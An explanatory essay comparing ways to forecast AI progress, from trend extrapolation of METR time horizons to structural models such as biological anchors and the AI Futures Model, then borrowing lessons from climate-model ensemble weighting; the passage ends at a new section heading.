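The early evidence on rates of improvement was reassuring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on the more and less messy halves. METR later found similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different levels. But these were all benchmark tasks, and METR says in its paper that it can't rule out meaningfully slower progress on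 real software engineering work.

In November 2026 METR added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess, and in another they scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Models are therefore weaker at tasks that are hard to score, but Kinniment and colleagues report that they are getting better at them.

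Tests on actual office work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the stronger claim that the rates differ too. He compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the inferred time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap were constant, it would amount to a delay of about a year and a half at the fast rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a very short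 record, and staff may hand over harder work as they come to trust the models, which would hide some of the improvement. If the slower growth continues for another year, it will be difficult to attribute to a short record or harder tasks.

Epoch AI's own *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some support to Naam's side. The three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. A fourth, on machine-learning problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

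The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore a reasonable basis for forecasting AI progress on checkable software tasks over the next year. Applying it to work that depends on judgement is much riskier. For that work, the older seven-month doubling time plus a delay of a year or more seems a safer guess, but it is still a guess because METR's tests of judgement are too new to have a trend.

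## The case for modelling the causes of progress

If every AI so far has failed at a task, the past scores are all zero, and a trend line through them stays at zero. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) bases his case against pure extrapolation on this problem. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard. For tasks it can't do at all, or does very badly, he thinks forecasters should work out how difficult the task is and what resources it would take to automate it. He expects most of the economic gains from AI to come from such tasks, so he thinks forecasters who only extrapolate from current abilities will greatly underestimate AI's effects.

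### Abilities that earlier forecasters left out

As evidence, Erdil cites forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of the AI of the day. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At the rate they reported, human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation the computer might meet. Neural networks that learn from examples soon made that assumption wrong.

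By the mid-2010s the most successful of these networks learned from labelled data to make predictions, such as whether a photo contained a cat, and some economists began to describe AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. Systems that write and draw came later. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it has no entry for answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics.

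A more recent example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction of the arithmetic, language models could affect tasks that account for about 20% of US wages, and automating about 23% of those would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 30%. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total would fall by 15% and productivity would rise by about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

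Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a technology like today's language models but better. He objects to the 20%, which describes what language models could do around 2023 and stays fixed for a decade. If the share rose to 60%, the same arithmetic would give 2.4%.

These examples are weaker evidence against trend lines than Erdil suggests. Only Hanson extended a rate of progress. Frey and Osborne had a theory about what computers need in order to do a job, so their mistake was closer to a structural model with a wrong equation. Erdil also chose the examples, and the best-known forecast he cites on the other side, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, is not yet due. But the examples show that a measured trend gives no information about abilities nobody has thought to measure.

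### Calculating from the brain instead

Erdil's alternative starts from the fact that human brains exist. He argues that, for any mental task a person can do, four things should be enough to build a neural network that does it too.

- **Computing speed.** The brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second.
- **Training compute.** A person lives for about a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30, so a brain uses about 10^24 operations while it learns.
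- **Data.** The network needs as much as a person takes in over those years.
- **A learning algorithm as good as the brain's.** It must fit in less than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to contain it. Evolution also found it with less than 10^45 operations, a ceiling Erdil takes from thermodynamic limits on useful computation.

Developers already have the first three for most tasks, so they lack only the algorithm. Nobody knows how much compute it will take to find. Erdil estimates that AI developers had already used 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and he takes evolution's 10^45 as the ceiling. He spreads the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude in between, of which there are 15 if the search starts from 10^30. He expected total compute to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this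 to allow for errors in his forecasting model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the AI.

Changing the endpoints makes a modest difference. Starting from 10^26 gives 16%, and lowering the ceiling to 10^41 gives 27%. The assumption of an even spread matters much more, and there is little evidence for it. Someone who believed the right algorithm was probably close to existing ones, or probably very far from them, could get almost any answer from the same four facts.

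Modelling causes can also suggest which abilities AI will develop first. Erdil expects AI to reach human level sooner in scientific reasoning than in perception and movement, where the human brain has much more efficient algorithms. METR's two-minute time horizon for making coffee is consistent with this. Someone extrapolating trends in 2016 would have had no scores to help them guess the order.

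### Biological anchors: how much compute, and when

Ajeya Cotra worked out a similar idea in much more detail in a 2020 draft report, which Epoch AI later explained step by step. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could afford that much.

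She answered the first question by weighting six "biological anchors", which are different ways to estimate the training compute from biology.

| Anchor | What sets the compute needed | Median, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that runs on as much compute as a brain and gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
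| Genome | The same, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that all six are far too low. Cotra's lifetime figure is ten thousand times Erdil's estimate for roughly the same years of learning. She adjusted it upwards partly because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones.

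Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors. To calculate them, she multiplied the compute a network uses per second of experience by the amount of experience it needs. That amount depends on how many examples the network needs, which grows with its size, and how long each example takes. The horizon in these anchors, which is unrelated to METR's time horizon, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. This is very short for a network learning to predict the next word, but might be years for one learning to run a company. Cotra named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty, and it ranges over a factor of a billion.

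The second half of Cotra's report projects the supply of compute from three trends. Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025. If algorithms take 2.5 years to double in efficiency, the three trends add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year, or a tenfold rise about every two and a half years. Each extra factor of ten in the compute needed delays transformative AI by that long. The long-horizon anchor requires over 300 times as much compute as the medium one, but this adds only about six years. The delays get longer once the trends slow, because Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and let prices level off after a millionfold fall.

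Combining the two halves gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

A structural model of this kind still extrapolates trends, but it extrapolates the three supply inputs instead of the outcome. This helps when the inputs are easier to forecast than the outcome, as spending may be for a few years, because companies announce budgets and order chips in advance. It doesn't help if the trend in algorithmic efficiency is as uncertain as the trend in benchmark scores.

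In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI could arrive. Epoch AI's explanation similarly describes Cotra's answer as a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI and researchers may find a more efficient one.

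### Letting AI do part of the research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at the same pace however good AI becomes. Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy dropped that assumption in his report on a compute-centric framework for AI takeoff. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the model online, with settings that readers can change. Davidson kept the brain as a guide to how much compute full automation requires, but let AI take over research one task at a time. The model runs in a loop:

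1. Developers spend money on chips and research, and effective compute grows.
2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in AI research and chip design.
3. AI's work on those tasks adds to what people do, so total research effort rises.
4. More research effort produces more efficient software and better chips.
5. These raise effective compute again, and the loop returns to step 2.

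An important input is the gap between the effective compute needed for AI to do 20% of the tasks and the amount needed for it to do all of them. AI goes from minor help to full automation within a few cycles of the feedback loop if the gap is small, but only after many years of partly automated research if it is large.

*GATE* (2025) adds the rest of the economy. One part of the model calculates effective compute from investment, and another uses effective compute to calculate which jobs AI can do. Automation then raises economic output, and higher output pays for more investment in AI. The paper calls this an integrated assessment model, a term climate economists use for models that link the economy and the climate.

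Davidson's model, with its original settings, gave 2040 for AI that could do almost everything a person can. According to the AI Futures Project, using more recent figures for compute and algorithms brings the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s, without changing the equations. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### The equation behind the feedback

Davidson's model and GATE both use what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model to turn research effort into better software. In its simplest form it is

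*g* = *a* × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

Here *S* is how much the software gets out of each unit of compute, and *g* is the growth rate of *S*. *R* is research effort and *a* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if new researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many people make less than twice as much progress. The exponent *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves and researchers use up the easy ideas.

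Suppose first that people do all the research, and companies keep hiring so that *R* doubles every year. Software growth settles at a steady *λ*/*β* doublings a year, the rate at which *R*^*λ* rises as fast as *S*^*β*. This is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and a forecaster who extended it would do well. But if hiring stops and *β* is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the forecaster could not have foreseen this from the earlier line. The equation explains the trend and identifies a condition under which it ends.

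Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that better software means proportionally more research effort, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. With *R* proportional to *S*, the equation becomes

*g* ∝ *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

Every time *S* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(*λ* − *β*), and the time to the next doubling is divided by the same number. With *β* = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, the results are:

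| | *λ* = 1.2 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | The same | 15% longer |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Ten doublings (a thousandfold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

In the first column, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Physical limits would prevent this in a real system, but the result shows why people who work with these models talk about an intelligence explosion. In the last column, AI also does all the research, but progress slows down. For an explosion, AI has to replace human researchers and *λ* has to be greater than *β*, so that extra effort helps more than the shortage of easy ideas hurts.

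The fast and slow cases are very hard to tell apart early on, because after two doublings they differ by only about three months. This is both the best argument for structural models and their greatest practical difficulty, since whether a thousandfold improvement takes six years or twenty depends on a small difference in a number that nobody has measured well.

Research also needs chips to run experiments on, and better software does not create more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort depends equally on labour and experiment compute, so that quadrupling one while the other stays fixed only doubles *R*. *R* then rises with the square root of *S*, and the exponent becomes *λ*/2 − *β*. With *λ* = 1.2, each doubling now takes 32% longer than the last, instead of 13% less time, and *λ* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate without more chips. Economists have measured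 how well machines can substitute for labour in manufacturing, but it's unclear how far their results apply to AI research.

### Coding, experiments and research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats these bottlenecks in more detail. Its developers, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, think METR's time horizons now provide better evidence than the brain does about how much effective compute full automation will need. They extend METR's trend as a function of effective compute rather than time, so the time horizon grows more slowly if companies run short of chips, energy, money or recruits, and faster if AI helps with research. They also allow for each doubling to be easier than the last, even without AI's help.

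The first of the model's three stages ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The developers choose a time horizon they think would be long enough for this, and the model calculates when AI will reach that horizon.

After coding is automated, somebody still has to decide what to try. The second stage therefore tracks what the developers call research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. By then the company can write far more experiments than it has the chips to run, so further improvements in coding help less and less, while better taste gets more out of every experiment. The stage ends when AI matches the taste of the best human researcher and can do the whole job of research.

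In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The simulations range from superintelligence within months to a burst of progress that fades until more chips arrive. The outcome depends largely on whether better research taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. The developers estimate this from how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than an average researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. They based the rate at which taste improves on how fast AI has passed through the human range on various past measures.

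With Lifland's median estimates, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone would not produce an explosion. But in 38% of simulations the doublings got shorter, and in 17% each took less than 70% as long as the last. Progress is somewhat faster in the full model, because compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. The full model gives a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year.

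The developers write that they based only some of the parameters on data and guessed the rest intuitively. They also adjust the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo didn't trust the model very much on when the later stages would begin, and trusted it even less on how fast they would go, but he trusted no other single method more.

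### When one guess decides the answer

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the most thorough criticism of this kind of modelling. He criticised the AI Futures Project's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, which estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that a company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

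Titotal objected mainly to the shape of one curve, to which the modellers gave a probability of 40–45%. The curve starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The infinite series of doubling times (4.5 months, 4.05, about 3.6, and so on) adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at 45 months, and the formula gives meaningless values after that.

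The forecast date then hardly depends on the measured starting time horizon. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a time horizon of ten years. Getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on this curve. Getting there from 15 *nanoseconds*, a time horizon 60 billion times shorter, takes about 52 doublings, or 45 months, which is only eight months longer. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take over 13 years longer.

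Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than the 3–30% one of the forecasters had estimated. One version of the model appeared to rely on a curve fitted to a benchmark of research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. Titotal argued that with only 11 data points, adding parameters made the forecast look more rigorous than it was.

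The modellers accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. The backwards run had exposed a bug, and fixing it moved the median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. Together with other corrections, many in response to a second critic, the fix shifted Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

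They continued to defend a curve that grows faster than exponentially. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argue that going from a 1,000-year time horizon to 2,000 years would take fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, because very long tasks all depend on the same ability to plan, check and correct. In their original write-up, though, they had conceded that the time horizon stays finite as long as an AI's success rate keeps falling on longer tasks. Titotal objected that an infinite time horizon, read literally, would require a task that takes a person an infinite amount of time.

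In a LessWrong post, the researcher Jacob Hilton called it unreasonable to give even 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. The modellers answered that their reasons were conceptual and did not come from the fit. That answer is partly fair, but an argument that the curve must bend eventually does not establish when it will bend, and the 10% figure that set the date had no evidence of its own.

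The successor model still depends heavily on how much easier each doubling is than the last, a parameter that Thomas Kwa of METR warned could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. In Kokotajlo's runs, with his other settings fixed, replacing faster-than-exponential growth with a constant rate delayed the forecast by five years, to 2034. Using the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brought it back to 2030. The dispute over where to start a trend line therefore also affects the structural model, and the extra equations don't settle it.

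Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It tracks the share of research work that AI can do, and does not require a guess about which time horizon amounts to full automation. If AI does a share *f* of the work, people have only 1 − *f* left to do, so the same staff can get through 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. This factor is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore adds about as much as going from zero to 98%.

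Kwa's median forecast for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, assuming current rates of growth in compute and algorithms. In most of the simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa calls the assumptions deliberately conservative and concludes that AI could become extremely powerful within about a decade even if it never fully automates coding or gains superhuman research taste. A much smaller model gives a broadly similar picture, but this is only mildly reassuring because METR built it from the larger one.

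### Whether a sketch would do as well

The blogger dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, doubts that the mathematics contributed much. Intuitive and mathematical forecasters both think hard and make up some numbers, but mathematical forecasters also make up a model and put the numbers into it. Their forecasts are harder to argue with, although they contain just as many made-up numbers.

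Dynomight thinks simulation is worth the trouble when people understand a system's rules well but the rules interact in ways too complicated to follow in one's head. Global temperature meets both conditions. For the number of countries with nuclear weapons in 2105, dynomight would trust a good forecaster's intuition over a simulation, because the rules would have to cover most of world politics. The AI 2027 model also did poorly on the second condition. It had no separate variables for compute, money and algorithms, so dynomight saw it as essentially a forecast of how fast one line on a graph would rise.

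Dynomight drew 50 freehand curves on top of METR's data, each a plausible future, and counted how many had crossed a given time horizon by each year. Half reached an 80% time horizon of one month by 2032, and half reached one year by late 2034. Only 54% reached ten years by 2050. Anyone can see exactly what such a forecast assumes, and it can't contain a hidden bug.

Freehand curves have biases too. Someone who has drawn one very fast future may feel silly drawing ten more like it, even if fast futures are the most likely. Dynomight tried to prevent this by looking at only one curve at a time, but the results still look slow. Only 10% of the curves reached a one-month time horizon before about September 2028. If 80% time horizons are still around a fifth as long as 50% ones, the latest METR figures imply 80% time horizons of between five and six hours for the best public models. At 3.6 months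 per doubling, those models would reach one month in the spring of 2028, earlier than in roughly 90% of dynomight's curves. That pace may not last, but a forecast from 2025 should probably have given it more than a 10% chance.

Dynomight's complaint about missing variables no longer applies to the AI Futures Model, which has separate inputs for compute, human labour and experiment compute. The condition that the rules be well understood is a more lasting problem, because nobody knows the equation that relates research taste to progress.

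Modellers reply that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway. A student deciding whether to start law school is betting on what AI will be able to do in ten years, even if she refuses to put a number on it. Zvi adds in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get critiques as thoughtful as titotal's is to publish a wrong answer at length, then listen and make the model less wrong. An explicit model lets critics find the guess they disagree with and change it, as titotal did.

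When a structural model's forecast changes, forecasters can trace the change to particular assumptions, which nobody could do for a forecast based on intuition. The AI Futures Project did this when it compared its old and new models. With a faster-than-exponential curve and median settings in both, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Lifland attributed about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns. New parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each added about a year.

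But very little of this shift came from news about AI. The developers write that improving the model changed their forecast more than all new evidence since April 2025. If eight months of rethinking can move the forecast by five years, the range of results from any one version of the model is too narrow, because it covers uncertainty about the parameters but not the chance that the equations are wrong.

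## The case for weighting many models, as climate science does

Climate scientists can't be sure of their equations either, because their models only approximate clouds, ocean currents and ice. They therefore rely on many models, which different groups build and run under the same conditions, and they use observations to help decide how much each result should count.

An AI forecaster who took this view would want both the AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler one, along with several models by people who think differently. She would give these two less combined weight than two independent models, because METR built the second from the first.

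Weighting many models works only if the models differ in ways that matter, and if the past contains some evidence about which are better. Climate scientists have had trouble with both conditions.

### Shared experiments, forcing and output

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) organises the comparisons. "Coupled" means the models link the atmosphere to the oceans, land and ice. CMIP began in 1995 with a handful of models. It has since played a central role in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025, *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*).

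Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*, set out the rules for the sixth round. Every group that takes part must simulate:

1. the atmosphere of recent decades, using observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice;
2. the climate before industrialisation, with no change in forcing;
3. a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide;
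4. a rise in carbon dioxide of 1% a year;
5. the climate from 1850 to the near present.

The experiment gives a conditional prediction in Lorenz's sense, since it shows how a model would respond if carbon dioxide quadrupled overnight, which nobody expects to happen. Such a large increase makes the model's response easy to distinguish from its natural fluctuations. The experiment also saves computing time, because simulating climate sensitivity directly takes thousands of model years. Scientists often estimate it from the first 150 years after a quadrupling instead, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a research group at the University of Victoria in Canada.

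The organisers also supply the forcing, including records of greenhouse gases, land use, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. Eyring and colleagues acknowledge that letting each group choose its own data might better represent the uncertainty about past forcing. But it would then be hard to tell whether two models disagreed because of their physics or their inputs. Inputs can matter a great deal; newer figures alone shifted the forecast of Davidson's takeoff model.

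To project future climate, the groups use a common set of emissions scenarios, which researchers revise for each round. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the highest scenario in the new set has lower emissions this century than the highest in earlier sets.

Finally, the groups publish their results in a standard format, so a researcher without a supercomputer can compare dozens of models. This work is expensive, and Dunne and colleagues note that the modelling groups bear most of the cost, while the credit often goes to whoever analyses the results.

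### Three ways to build an ensemble

An ensemble can vary the starting state, the parameters or the model itself, and each of these measures a different uncertainty.

In the simplest kind of ensemble, a group runs one model many times with the same forcing but slightly different starting states. The runs drift apart as Lorenz's did, and their spread gives the natural variability. Bordoni, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The futures of climate modeling*, credit such ensembles with showing how much this variability matters for regional predictions. But because all the runs use the same model, they share any faults it has.

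A parameter ensemble keeps a model's equations and changes uncertain numbers in them, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. The AI Futures Project does this when it draws thousands of settings for its model. Climate scientists have found that this method misses errors in the equations themselves. In *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues describe a model that needed different settings to work best in the Amazon rainforest and in the Indonesian one. No single setting could fix both, so the error had to lie in the equations. They also describe a very large parameter ensemble in which features of the simulated climate predicted each version's climate sensitivity. The relation was statistically solid within that ensemble but predicted inaccurately for models that other groups had built.

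A multi-model ensemble combines models with different equations, so it is the only one of the three that gives any measure of structural error. CMIP is mainly an ensemble of this kind. *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS) for regional applications* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 60 named models in CMIP's sixth round. Some groups submitted a single run and others submitted 50 runs of the same model, so a plain average over runs would give some models 50 times the weight of others.

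Climate scientists call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity" because it includes whatever models the participating groups have the resources to run. Nobody selected the models to cover the range of plausible ones. The spread of their results is therefore not a probability distribution, although people often read it as one.

### Why one model, one vote fell out of favour

For a long time, climate scientists usually gave every model the same weight. *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues, 2017) lists the assumptions behind this "model democracy": the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible, and scattered around the truth, with a range that matches the real uncertainty.

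Strictly speaking, none of this holds. The range would be too wide if it included a model of Venus, and too narrow if every model left out the same process. Knutti and colleagues write that nobody knows whether the actual range is too wide or too narrow, and that this may differ by quantity or region.

For Arctic sea ice, some climate models are clearly less plausible than others. Some simulate almost no September ice today, while others simulate more ice in 2100 than there is now. Averaging the two makes little sense, because a model whose ice is already gone can't be used directly to predict when the real ice will disappear.

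Climate models are not independent, because modellers borrow from each other. A group may copy another group's entire model, rename it and change a few parts, or take only its ocean component. This avoids wasted effort, but outsiders can't easily see it. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, point out that few models have public source code, so users may assume that models with different names are independent.

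Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, found these family ties from the models' output alone. They grouped models by how similar their temperature or rainfall patterns were, and models from the same institution, or with versions of the same atmospheric model, ended up close together. In a 2013 follow-up, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman found that most models in the fifth round were also strongly tied to their predecessors.

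Kuma and his co-authors traced the ancestry of 167 climate models through publications and documentation. The 2023 version of their paper sorts the models into 12 main families. The three largest account for about 70% of the sixth-round ensemble, up from 52% in the fifth. Earlier research they cite estimated that 24 models from the third round were equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

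Models with shared ancestry can still give different results. The two largest families in the sixth round have 17 and 14 models, and their climate sensitivities spread widely around the average. Each modelling group tunes its own version, which can change a model's behaviour a great deal. But the six models in another family, descended from the British Hadley Centre's atmosphere model, all have similar feedbacks, and the family's climate sensitivity is above average.

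### The models that ran too hot

The weaknesses of weighting all models equally became hard to ignore in the sixth round, when several models simulated much more warming than other evidence supported. That round's newer, more detailed models had a wider range of climate sensitivities, from about 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in the fifth round.

Double counting explains part of the change. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reports that weighting by ancestry, which splits an ancestor's weight among its descendants, lowers the average climate sensitivity by about 0.25°C in the sixth round but makes almost no difference in the fifth. Merrifield and colleagues grouped models into families by their output and weighted each family equally, which lowered the median by 0.43°C. But removing duplicates doesn't correct a model that is too hot and has no relatives.

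For its Sixth Assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC stopped estimating climate sensitivity from the average and spread of the models. Instead, it combined what scientists know about individual feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and evidence from climates of the distant past, such as ice ages. It also considered emergent constraints, which use a relationship across models between something observable now and a future quantity. Climate models still contributed, for example to estimates of how clouds respond to warming, but a model with high sensitivity no longer raised the estimate just by being in the ensemble.

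| | Climate sensitivity | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC Fifth Assessment (2013), likely range | 1.5–4.5°C | None given |
| Sixth-round models, full spread | 1.8–5.6°C | – |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment (2021), likely range | 2.5–4.0°C | 3°C |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment (2021), very likely range | 2.0–5.0°C | 3°C |

The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The likely range halved in width while the spread of the models grew.

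Combining evidence can narrow a range this much because independent errors partly cancel. If two independent estimates each have a typical error of 1°C, their average has a typical error of about 0.7°C. If both estimates contain the same mistake, averaging doesn't reduce it, but someone who assumes the errors are independent will still calculate 0.7°C. Ice cores and thermometers are less likely to share a mistake than two models that use the same cloud code.

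Kuma and colleagues note that other parts of the same IPCC report still use simple averages, which give every model equal weight.

### Weighting by accuracy and independence

Knutti and colleagues propose a formula that keeps all the models but counts some for less. A model loses weight if it matches observations poorly, and also if it closely resembles other models in the ensemble. The weight of model *i* is

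*w*ᵢ = exp(−(*D*ᵢ/*σ*_D)²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/*σ*_S)²))

*D*ᵢ is the distance between model *i* and observations, and *S*ᵢⱼ is the distance between models *i* and *j*. Both are root-mean-square differences, meaning the square root of the average squared difference across all points. The constants *σ*_D and *σ*_S set how large a distance has to be before it matters. After calculating the weights, the researcher divides each by their total so that they add up to one.

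The numerator measures accuracy and equals 1 for a model that matches observations perfectly, 0.37 for one at a distance of *σ*_D, and 0.02 at twice that distance. The denominator measures how much the ensemble duplicates the model. It is about 1 for a model unlike any other, so that model's weight barely changes. If an exact copy of that model is added, the distance between the two is zero, so the exponential equals 1 and the denominator rises to about 2. Each then gets half the original weight, and the ensemble's result stays the same.

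Suppose that three models are equally accurate and project warming of 5, 5 and 2 degrees. The plain mean is 4. If the first two are copies, and the third is very different from both, the denominators are 2, 2 and 1. After dividing by the total, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the weighted mean is

(1/4 × 5) + (1/4 × 5) + (1/2 × 2) = 3.5

This is the same as the average of 5 and 2, as it should be, because there are really only two models.

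Near-copies lose less weight than exact copies. If the first two models are a distance of *σ*_S apart, each one's weight is divided by 1.37, and the weighted mean is about 3.8.

### What the formula leaves to judgement

The two constants are choices, and *σ*_D in particular can change the result a lot. Suppose the copies in the three-model example are now at a distance of 1 from observations and the third model is at a distance of 2.

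| *σ*_D | Weight on the two copies together | Weight on the third model | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | 4.0 |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 3.5 |

A small *σ*_D puts nearly all the weight on the most accurate models, while with a very large one, accuracy has no effect on the weights. Every row uses the same observations and projections.

The researcher also has to decide which observations to use. For Arctic sea ice, Knutti and colleagues chose the average September ice extent, its trend since 1980, average temperatures for each month, and how much those temperatures vary from year to year. They had physical reasons for these choices. For example, a model in which ice loss strongly amplifies warming tends to lose ice quickly in both the past and the future. Knutti and colleagues think equal weights may be safest for the many other projections that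 have no such obvious guide.

A more basic objection is that a model that matches the past well may not predict the future well. A model can match today's climate because two of its errors cancel. If warming changes one error more than the other, they will no longer cancel. Kuma and colleagues add that a model with better physics may match observations less well because its developers tuned it less. The same worry applies to AI forecasting models that fit a few years of benchmark scores, since several very different equations can fit the same scores.

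Weighting by accuracy can also make the range too narrow. In one comparison that Kuma and colleagues cite, it improved the average but made the estimate of the spread worse, whereas weighting by independence improved both. This suggests that weighting by independence, which removes double counting, is safer. But two groups that separately arrive at the right answer will produce similar results, and the formula may treat them as copies. Later versions of the method reduce this risk by using different measurements for accuracy and for independence, as Merrifield and colleagues describe.

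Excluding models is also politically difficult, because some people consider it inappropriate for an international assessment to throw out a participating group's model. Knutti and colleagues suggest asking which models are adequate for a particular purpose rather than which is best overall. A model could then get little weight in a projection of Arctic ice and a lot in a projection of monsoon rain.

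### Treating one model as the truth

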